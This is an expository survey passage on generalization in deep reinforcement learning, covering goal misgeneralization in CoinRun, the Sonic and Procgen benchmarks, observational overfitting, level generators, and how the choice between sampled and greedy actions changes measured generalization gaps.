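CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so training on more of its levels can't teach an agent what to do when the coin is elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agents still ran past the coin when it was moved. Cobbe and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test performance for a similar network trained on far fewer levels.

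Agents also ran past moved coins in the *Goal Misgeneralization* replication, which used a different learning algorithm and had almost 100 million seeds available for training. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they mostly collected moved coins by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a sense of how often that happens. Their retrained PPO agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages are not comparable between the two papers.)

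Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". They ran its value function on 950 images from different points in CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. So the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to associate reward with the wall.

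When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past a moved coin much less often, and raising that share reduced the failure further. Those 2,000 or so levels were the only ones where running to the end and getting the coin led to different rewards.

It is surprising that so few levels with moved coins were enough. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits about 55% of moved coins, as in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, then moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its overall completion rate by only about 0.9 percentage points. That is less than the failure rate of about 2% that the IMPALA agents of Cobbe and colleagues still had on ordinary levels after training on the unbounded set.

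*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why a small share of training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough in other games. If that share is α and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in average training return. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong policy can be the final one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it doesn't conflict with the 2% result.

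In their grid mazes, a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, a mouse given ordinary training reliably went to it only if the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, having it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough. Langosco and colleagues had not tried shares between 0 and 2% in CoinRun, so the minimum there is unknown. In their own maze game, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around one corner, and agents kept relying on its usual location until that region was quite large.

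Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that estimate how far the agent falls short of the best possible return on each level and train it more often on the levels with the largest shortfall. In the corner game, these methods worked when only 1% of training levels had the cheese outside the corner. When every training level had the cheese in the corner, the methods could succeed only if they also edited the levels and moved the cheese.

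## Sonic and other games with human-designed test levels

All CoinRun levels come from one generator, so testing on held-out CoinRun levels can't show how well an agent would do on a hand-designed level. The Sonic benchmark, which Cobbe and colleagues name as the most direct inspiration for CoinRun, uses levels from commercial video games. Only a few dozen levels were available, and agents may practise on the test levels before their score is final.

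### The Sonic benchmark

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player mostly runs to the right. The games consist of zones, each with its own objects and textures, and most zones contain several acts with different layouts. They randomly picked zones with more than one act, then picked one act from each, which gave 11 test levels and left 47 for training. In a test level, the agent therefore meets mostly familiar objects in a new layout.

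An agent earns up to 9,000 points for its progress to the right, scaled so that every level is worth the same. It also gets a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 points and falls to zero after about five minutes. Some levels require a long detour to the left, which lowers the score at first, so the agents trained on a modified reward that didn't penalize moving backward.

The agent plays each test level for 1 million steps, or about 18 hours, and can keep learning throughout. Its score is its average return over all the episodes in that period, so it depends on both what the agent learned from the training levels and how fast it learns the new one. For example, an agent that earns 3,000 points per episode from the start and never improves would score 3,000, and so would an agent that improves steadily from zero to 6,000, if its episodes are equally long. Nichol and colleagues intended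 the test to be easier than a zero-shot test but harder than one with unlimited practice.

"Gotta Learn Fast" tested PPO and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Sonic levels. Some agents learned each test level from scratch, and others had first trained on all 47 training levels.

| Player | Average score over the test period | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
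| JERK (ignores the screen) | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, pretrained | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, pretrained | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | 7,438 | |

Pretraining doubled PPO's score and helped on 10 of the 11 levels. But about a third of the average gain came from one level in Green Hill Zone, where the pretrained agent scored 8,769 and people scored 8,166. Rainbow gained only 220 points from pretraining, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs, and its final score was the same with or without it.

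The four people practiced for two hours on the training levels and played each test level for one hour. They scored more than twice as high as the best agent, which had far more time on each test level. They also knew a great deal about video games and falling objects before they started.

The pretrained PPO agent averaged 5,084 on its training levels. After about 50 million steps of pretraining, its training score kept rising but its test score after fine-tuning did not. Nichol and colleagues describe this as the point where the agent starts to overfit. Its zero-shot score had barely improved since the first few million steps.

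The main score is not a clean measure of generalization, as a simple script called JERK shows. JERK runs right, jumps at random and backs up when it stops making progress. It stores the action sequences that scored highest and replays them more and more often, much like the Brute on Atari. It beat PPO trained from scratch, and on three of the 11 levels it beat every learning agent, pretrained or not. The benchmark adds random delays, but each lasts only one frame, so they may disrupt a stored sequence less than Atari's sticky actions would. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization.

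A public contest based on the benchmark had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that teams received scores and videos from five leaderboard levels while they worked. Because teams could overfit their algorithms to those levels, the final used 11 new ones made by skilled designers. The winner scored 4,692 with an improved version of pretrained PPO, compared with 4,070 for the original version. But the runner-up scored 4,446 by training Rainbow from scratch on each level, after finding that pretraining made its results worse. An agent can therefore score well on this test without transferring anything from earlier training.

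### The timer as a cue

Song and colleagues used the same Sonic levels for a zero-shot test. They trained agents to an average of 5,000 points on the 47 training levels, then tested them on the other 11. Saliency maps, which work like the importance maps in the Pong experiments, highlighted the timer in the corner, along with clouds and background textures, which move backward as Sonic runs forward.

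The timer is useful in training because a level plays out in nearly the same way each time. If the agent always reaches a certain gap after 12 seconds, it can learn to jump when the timer shows 12. On a new level, there may be no gap at that moment. Song and colleagues found that an agent could reach 5,000 points in training when it could see only the scoreboard, which contains the timer.

They then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The average test return rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small network that DQN used, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so this small improvement is probably real. The test episodes began from various positions, so their returns aren't directly comparable with the 5,000 points in training. Still, covering the scoreboard clearly didn't solve the problem. The clouds were still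 visible, and the agents also had to cope with new layouts.

Song and colleagues call this reliance on irrelevant features of the observations *observational overfitting*. The problem may also affect Atari agents. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used saliency maps to argue that a strong Atari agent relied on spurious visual features, and found that DQN had difficulty learning when those features were masked.

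### Adding irrelevant features to a fixed task

Sonic levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so a low test score can have several causes. To isolate observational overfitting, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent observed:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the true state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The function *f* turns *s* into useful features that look the same in every level, *g*<sub>θ</sub> turns it into features that depend on the level's seed θ, and *h* combines the two. The rules and rewards never change, so any gap must come from the observations.

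A linear version shows how an agent can be perfect in training and still fail. Suppose the best action is *Ps*, where *P* is a matrix. The agent observes *W*<sub>c</sub>*s*, which is encoded the same way in every level, and *W*<sub>θ</sub>*s*, which is encoded differently in each. Both encodings preserve the full state, and multiplying by the transpose of the matrix recovers it. On a single training level, the agent can therefore use any mixture of the two:

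$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = \alpha Ps + (1-\alpha)Ps = Ps$$

Every value of α gives a perfect training score. On a new level, the second term decodes the state with the wrong matrix, so only α = 1 works everywhere. For a simplified version with one time step, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the irrelevant part, so some gap between training and test performance is unavoidable. In their longer linear experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features.

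They also tested neural networks on standard simulated control tasks, using PPO and 10 training levels. Test scores improved in some tasks, such as Swimmer, but not in others. Larger networks often did better. When the observations were artificial images, the networks ranked in the same order as on CoinRun.

In a memorization test, Song and colleagues removed the useful features and left only those that changed between levels. On a linear task, the small DQN-style network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorize two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network could not memorize even two. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in their mazes, where larger convolutional networks memorized more. Song and colleagues suggest that the design of the IMPALA networks steers training away from solutions that memorize. But they trained every network with the same settings,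 so the larger ones may have failed partly because those settings suited them badly.

### One level, four levels or a generator

Sonic has too few levels to show whether a generator could replace hand-designed training levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using four simple arcade games, each with five human-designed levels and a generator with adjustable difficulty. They trained agents with A2C, a version of A3C whose workers update the network together.

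The most detailed comparison was in Zelda, where the player must take a key to a door and can kill enemies for extra points. Some agents trained on one human-designed level and some on four. Others trained on a newly generated level in every episode. For some of these agents, the levels were always at the highest difficulty. For the rest, difficulty was set on a scale from 0 to 1, rising by 0.01 after each win and falling by 0.01 after each loss. The table gives average scores after 60 million steps, with scores on training levels in italics.

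| Training | Generated, hardest | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 0.51 | *6.97* | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 only | 0.07 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | *5.93* |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | *6.95* | *7.17* | *7.20* | *8.17* | 1.91 |
| Generated, hardest | 3.56 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
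| Random agent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

Agents trained on one level scored 87% or 74% of the maximum on that level. On the other human-designed levels, they did worse than random play in five of eight cases.

Generated levels helped considerably, and rising difficulty usually worked better than constant high difficulty. But among agents that hadn't trained on level 4, those trained on four human-designed levels did best on it. They scored 1.91, twice as much as agents with a practically unlimited supply of generated levels. This is only one test level and four training runs, but it suggests that a few human-designed levels can prepare agents for a new one better than any number of generated levels that differ slightly from human designs.

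Longer training on generated levels didn't necessarily improve performance on human-designed ones. When Justesen and colleagues extended training at the highest difficulty to 100 million steps, the score on new generated levels rose from 3.56 to 4.38, but the average over the five human-designed levels fell slightly, from 1.50 to 1.39.

Which human-designed levels an agent trains on also matters. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained agents on one or two levels from the same collection of games. In Zelda, only one pair of training levels produced agents that completed levels consistently. Agents learned poorly from pairs that included every type of enemy. In Missile Command, the first two levels contain only slow missiles, so training on them never exposes an agent to the faster ones in later levels.

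### When generated levels don't resemble human-designed ones

In the other three games, Justesen and colleagues trained agents only on generated levels. The next table compares the agents' scores on new generated levels at the highest difficulty with their average score on the five human-designed levels. The maximum is in brackets.

| Game and training difficulty | Generated levels | Human-designed levels | Random agent, human-designed levels |
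|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox, constant | 32.4 (51.8) | 28.4 (46.0) | −2.5 |
| Solarfox, rising | 21.4 (51.8) | 17.3 (46.0) | −2.5 |
| Frogs, constant | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| Frogs, rising | 0.57 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 |
| Boulderdash, constant | 8.3 (29.8) | 7.0 (50.0) | 2.0 |
| Boulderdash, rising | 4.9 (29.8) | 1.8 (50.0) | 2.0 |

In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging fire, the agent trained at constant difficulty earned about 62% of the maximum score on both generated and human-designed levels, though this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained with rising difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, a digging game with falling rocks, agents trained with rising difficulty kept dying, so their training levels never rose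 above a difficulty of 0.2. On human-designed levels, they did no better than random play.

Justesen and colleagues concluded that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on the level generator. To compare generated and human-designed levels, they generated 1,000 levels per game, plotted each layout as a point in two dimensions and looked for clusters. The human-designed levels fell within the generator's clusters in Solarfox but far from all the generated levels in Boulderdash, where the generator made irregular caves and the human designers left a fixed amount of open space. In Frogs, one human-designed level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced.

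The maps don't fully explain the scores. The other four Frogs levels lay near a cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost on those four too, and Justesen and colleagues weren't sure why. In Zelda, the map showed no outliers, but agents still scored much lower on human-designed levels. The method compares layouts cell by cell, so it can miss small differences that greatly affect play. Each comparison also uses a different game, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the generator from that of the game.

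In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the map generator. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal using laser distance readings, with maps from four generators. One scattered obstacles in open space, one made mazes, one connected random points with corridors, and one assembled varied layouts from tiles. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, with new maps throughout. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test maps on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three training runs.

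| Training maps | Open space | Mazes | Corridors | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The agent trained in open space drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in almost every maze. Training on mazes raised success there from 3.3% to 75.1%, so the failure was only partly due to mazes being harder for every agent. Training only on harder maps wasn't enough, because the agent trained on mazes drove too fast in open space, overshot the goal and sometimes circled it until time ran out. An agent trained on all four generators, with no extra training steps, nearly matched or beat each single-generator agent on maps from that agent's own generator.

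This supports the view that an agent can train on unlimited levels from one generator and still be badly prepared for levels of another kind. It doesn't show how agents would do on maps designed by people, because all the large tests used generated maps. In the few runs on a real robot, the agent trained on all four kinds reached its goal in a cluttered room but twice entered the same dead end in a maze-like course.

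If some of the target levels are available, a generator can learn from them. *DRED* fits a generative model to an initial set of levels and trains the agent on a mixture of those and newly generated ones. In a gridworld, its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next-best method on held-out levels. Methods that generated levels without using the target set shifted training too far from the target levels. The experimenters designed the task to expose this problem, so DRED's advantage may be smaller on other tasks. Other work on automatic level selection, such as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), also includes zero-shot tests on human-designed environments.

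## Procgen: sixteen generated games and what their gap measures

CoinRun is a single game, so its results may not hold for others. OpenAI therefore released Procgen, a set of 16 games, each with its own level generator, in December 2019. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues wanted to combine the variety of the Atari collection with a practically unlimited supply of held-out levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

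### The games and the usual test

CoinRun is one of the 16 games. In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. In Heist, the player searches a maze for colored keys that unlock the way to a gem. StarPilot is a shooting game with many small, fast projectiles. In FruitBot, a robot steers through gaps in walls and picks up fruit. The generators vary the layout, the artwork and the position or timing of objects.

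In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 color image and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Agents need little or no memory. The games are deterministic, so the same actions on the same level always lead to the same result.

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which control the range of levels the generator produces. Levels still vary a lot in difficulty within each setting. Cobbe and colleagues recommend the following conditions for measuring generalization.

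| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Computing time per game | about 3 GPU-hours | about 24 GPU-hours |

The agent then plays levels from the full range without further learning. Nearly all of these levels are new to it because the training levels are such a small part of that range.

Researchers still use this test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests them on the levels that follow. But a Procgen score doesn't always measure generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 100 easy and 100 hard levels per game and reports scores on those same 200 levels.

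### Normalized scores

The games award very different numbers of points. An excellent StarPilot player can earn about 64 points in the easy setting, while CoinRun pays at most 10. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return *R*:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

For most games, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible return or an estimate of it. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical limit is unclear, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps. *R*<sub>min</sub> is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. That agent can still learn useful habits, such as running right in CoinRun.

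In CoinRun, *R*<sub>min</sub> is 5 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 10. An agent that collects the coin in three-quarters of levels has a return of 7.5 and a normalized score of 0.5. An agent that collects it in half of levels has a normalized score of 0, the same as the agent that can't see the game.

### How many levels the games need

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they could generalize to new levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

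The recommended set of 500 training levels is near the point where agents begin to generalize, but in the most demanding games it is far too small to close the gap between training and test performance. Cobbe and colleagues chose it partly for that reason and partly because running the full range of training set sizes takes too much computation. A large gap is expected with this set, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing methods than for showing that overfitting exists.

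Results varied considerably between games. In some, the gap at 500 levels was small only because agents also did badly on the training levels. In many, the training score rose again once the training set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in both cases to an implicit curriculum of easy and hard levels.

A related experiment supports this explanation. In each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, Cobbe and colleagues hand-picked one difficult level and trained PPO on it alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight games. Random play almost never reached a reward on these levels, so the agent had nothing to learn from. A typical level would probably be easier to learn alone, but the result shows that a shortage of levels can lower the training score as well as the test score.

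Cobbe and colleagues also imitated Atari's fixed starting point. Each episode began on the same level and continued through the others in a fixed order until the agent failed. Agents learned to play the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in a random order at test time, the agents did so badly that Cobbe and colleagues concluded they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The fixed order may not be the cause, since these agents also saw far fewer different levels than agents in the standard test.

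### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues tested the small network that Mnih and colleagues used for DQN, and IMPALA networks with the usual number of channels, twice as many and four times as many. Quadrupling the channels gives roughly 16 times as many weights. Larger networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on new ones, although the gains varied between games.

The small network learned almost nothing, though it had done well in the original CoinRun. The Procgen version of CoinRun is harder because the image no longer shows the character's speed, and most of the other games may also be too varied for such a small network.

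As in the maze experiments, extra capacity did not make overfitting worse overall. Cobbe and colleagues lowered the learning rate for the wider networks and found no clear benefit from changing other settings, so poor tuning of the small network is unlikely to explain the whole difference between it and the wider ones.

### Sharper images and a network with fewer weights

By 2026, agents could nearly master the 200 easy training levels and still do much worse on new ones. Small objects are blurred in the standard 64 × 64 image, and in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) asked whether this contributed to the gap. They modified Procgen to draw the same scenes at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels, without showing the agent any more of the level.

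The study compares the IMPALA network with Impoola, a variant that differs in one step. Both turn the image into a grid of features. IMPALA then feeds every cell of the grid separately into the next layer, while Impoola first averages each feature over the whole grid. The researchers trained agents with PPO on all 16 games, using 200 easy levels, 25 million steps and five runs per game, and tested each agent on 2,500 episodes.

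With a 96 × 96 image and three times the usual channels, IMPALA passes 13,824 numbers to the next layer, so that layer contains 80% of the network's 4.4 million weights. Impoola passes on only 96 numbers, which reduces the total to 0.9 million weights.

Normalized training scores were about 0.9 for most combinations of network and resolution. Impoola's best test score was 0.674, at 112 × 112 pixels, and IMPALA's was 0.527, at 80 × 80. Both scores came from the widest networks in the study, which had four times the usual number of channels. At that width, Impoola's gap between training and test scores fell from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Its training score changed little, so the gap narrowed because the agents got better at new levels. IMPALA's gap persisted, and its test scores declined at the highest resolutions.

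Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot. They helped less in CoinRun, where the agent can see the obstacles well enough at 64 × 64. When Trumpp and colleagues removed the limit on training levels, the benefit was smaller overall. This suggests that sharper images mainly help agents generalize from a limited number of levels.

Impoola's advantage could come from having fewer weights, from ignoring position, or both. Trumpp and colleagues also tested IMPALA with its grid intact but with the output of the large layer reduced from 256 numbers to 50. Training scores fell and test scores rose, as one would expect if the large layer had been storing details of particular levels. A version of IMPALA with more convolutional layers also did better at high resolution. It passes on a smaller grid, but each of its features also covers more of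 the image, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

These experiments cover one learning algorithm and one set of games. Raising the resolution from 64 × 64 to 112 × 112 also made training take about 2.7 times as long. In the hard setting, after 100 million steps, sharper images improved both networks, although IMPALA still had the larger gap. (The paper gives the number of hard training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.)

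### Scores compared with random play

A normalized score of zero corresponds to *R*<sub>min</sub>, the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. An agent acting at random usually does worse, although Trumpp and colleagues describe zero as equivalent to a random policy. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured a random policy's score directly, on the same training and held-out levels that the trained agents played.

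Keshari is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint from September 2026. It covers eight Procgen games in the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out ones. For each game, Keshari trained PPO six times, three with the IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines features from several scales. Most agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount. Every network then played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on the held-out levels under each of two rules for choosing actions.

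A PPO network outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions. During evaluation, the agent can either sample from these probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action (greedy or argmax evaluation). The table lists average returns on held-out levels and *R*<sub>min</sub> from Cobbe and colleagues.

| Game | Random agent | Trained without seeing the screen (*R*<sub>min</sub>) | PPO, sampled actions | PPO, most probable action |
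|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the networks scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but about half as much as random play when they took the most probable action. Both results held in all six runs. A researcher's conclusion about whether the agents had learned something that works on new levels would therefore depend on how the agents chose their actions during testing.

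Neither rule is always better. FruitBot agents did better when they took the most probable action in all six runs, and in StarPilot the difference was within the noise. Researchers therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other with a fixed correction.

The random floor is also a low bar. In Dodgeball, the agents that sampled their actions did clearly better than random play but worse than an agent that trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, they were only slightly ahead of that agent. Keshari accepts that beating random play is not evidence of competence. (The values of *R*<sub>min</sub> come from separate experiments, so small differences from that column mean little.)

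### How one network earns two scores

The two rules give different policies whenever the network doesn't strongly favor one action. Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a dead end. The only way out is down, but the network gives "left" a probability of 0.30 and "down" 0.28. The greedy agent walks left into the wall. The screen doesn't change, so an agent without memory receives the same image and walks left again until time runs out. An agent that samples has a 28% chance of going down at each step, so its chance of still being stuck after ten steps is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%.

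This resembles the maze agent of Zhang and colleagues that stayed in a corner walking into walls for a whole episode. Such repetition would explain how a greedy agent can do worse than random play, which eventually gets out of most dead ends. Keshari considers it plausible but did not test it directly.

Another possible reason is that several of the 15 actions have the same effect. In Miner, for example, the three actions that include a left move all do the same thing. If the network gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and "up" a probability of 0.25, the total probability of moving left is 0.6, but the single most probable action is "up".

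Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. In Miner, the new rule chose a different kind of move on 38% of steps, but the agent still scored 0.47, below the random floor. In Heist, it scored 0.08. Split probabilities therefore probably don't explain the low greedy scores. However, Keshari identified equivalent actions from screens that a random agent had reached, and a trained agent may reach situations where those actions differ. In StarPilot, grouping the actions lowered the average score from 17.89 to 14.70, which suggests that some groups were wrong.

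The spread of the probabilities can be measured by the entropy of the policy:

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{15} p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is zero if the network gives one action all the probability and ln 15, or about 2.71, if all 15 actions are equally likely. Average entropy was 1.79 in StarPilot, 2.09 in Miner and 2.57 in Heist. An even choice among 13 actions would give about 2.57, so Heist agents had only weak preferences, and always taking the most probable action changed their behavior a lot.

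But high entropy alone doesn't show that an agent failed to learn. In Miner, the policy clearly worked, and 66% of its entropy came from spreading probability over actions with the same effect. Researchers sometimes take high entropy as a sign that training hasn't finished, which would have been a mistake for Miner.

### A gap between two scores at or below chance

Heist gives 10 points for reaching the gem and nothing otherwise. On held-out levels, the agents that sampled their actions reached it about 29% of the time, compared with about 32% for random play, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The greedy agents reached it about 5% of the time.

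The next table gives average returns in Heist. (The gaps use unrounded returns.)

| Agent | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| PPO, 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| PPO, 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| PPO, 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| PPO, 25 million steps, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

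After 8 million steps, the greedy agents had less than half the gap of the agents that sampled, but they did worse than random play on both sets of levels.

With more training, the sampled return on training levels rose to almost twice that of random play, while the return on held-out levels stayed at about the random level. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not account for the whole change.

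The random agent, measured on both sets of levels, has a gap of 0.39 even though it never learned anything. That difference is within the noise, but a small gap like this can arise when one sample of levels happens to be easier than the other.

The choice of test levels can affect comparisons between networks too. Unless the experimenter fixes a seed, Procgen draws a different subset of the held-out levels each time. When Keshari tested the two kinds of network on Heist with three draws, the *p*-value for the difference in their held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the draw.

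In CoinRun, the agents that sampled their actions scored 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. The gap was almost zero because the agents had not yet learned to play their training levels well.

### How other researchers choose actions

Keshari also checked the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects, from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all 11 sample actions for agents that learn a policy directly, such as PPO agents. In nine, the line of code that runs the evaluation doesn't specify how to choose actions. Three inherit sampling from a default setting, and the other six reuse the code that picks actions during training.

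Those six projects also report a running average of test returns collected while the agent is learning. The average mixes several versions of the network, so it doesn't measure the final network's performance. However, the agents never learn from the test episodes, and the projects measure training returns the same way.

The audit is partly reassuring, because sampling tests the policy that PPO trained and was the better rule in the games where greedy scores fell below random play. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. The audit covers released code, and a paper's results may have come from a different script.

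A mismatch is more likely when researchers use the most probable action for some measurements and sampled actions for others. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* evaluates agents with the most probable action, but its separate training curve uses sampled actions. Both cover the same 200 training levels, but their results could differ partly because of how the actions were chosen.

The choice may matter less for well-trained agents. Keshari's agents averaged a normalized score of 0.25 on their training levels after 8 million steps, compared with the 0.9 that Trumpp and colleagues report after 25 million. Keshari's agents also trained without the usual reward rescaling, which may have slowed learning. Stronger agents may favor one action more decisively, so the two rules would choose the same action more often.

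The Heist result persisted with longer training, though, and Cobbe and colleagues' chart for the easy setting also shows a held-out return of about 2 for that game, no better than random play. Most games had only six runs, so the study couldn't determine whether BigFish and BossFight agents beat random play by more than chance. Keshari also wrote the analysis plan after seeing initial results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

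Keshari recommends stating the action rule, fixing the seed for the test levels and reporting the random floor on both sets of levels. The advice is sensible even if the largest effects occur only in weak agents, because measuring the floor takes only minutes.

### When a gap near zero reflects the test

A strong agent can also have a small gap for an uninteresting reason, if the test items closely resemble the training items. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, raised this concern about language models that reinforcement learning had trained to answer questions. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both copies the test questions. Their measure is the advantage of the second copy as a share of its score:

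$$\text{Oracle Performance Gap} = \frac{P_{\text{trained on test}} - P_{\text{trained on training set}}}{P_{\text{trained on test}}}$$

Unlike the generalization gap, this measure compares two models on the same test.

On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger of Chen and colleagues' two main models initially scored 68.80%. It scored 74.04% after learning from the training questions and 74.00% after learning from the test questions instead. Across four benchmarks and both model sizes, the Oracle Performance Gap was between −0.8% and 1.1%. They conclude that the training and test questions are probably so similar that doing well on unseen questions is no longer much evidence of generalization.

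Similarity between the training and test questions can't be the whole explanation, because supervised training on the same benchmarks produced gaps of about 5% to 36%. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models only for correct final answers and may be a slow way to memorize particular questions. In that case, practising on the test questions would give little advantage even if they were quite different from the training questions.

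More demanding tests revealed weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues replaced a familiar mathematical rule in each problem with an invented one, such as a new order of operations, the larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In another test, they trained the same model on 2,000 closely related problems. Its score rose 7.25 percentage points on the most similar test problems but fell 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two answers.

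The same caution applies to Procgen, because each game's training and held-out levels come from the same generator.

Some newer benchmarks deliberately make the test different from the practice material. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar turn-based games for AI agents, has a few public demonstration games, but its main test games are private and use mechanics that the public ones don't fully cover. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model memory and tools. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear gains on the 25 public games from improving the harness automatically.

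## Simulated robots with changed starting positions and physics

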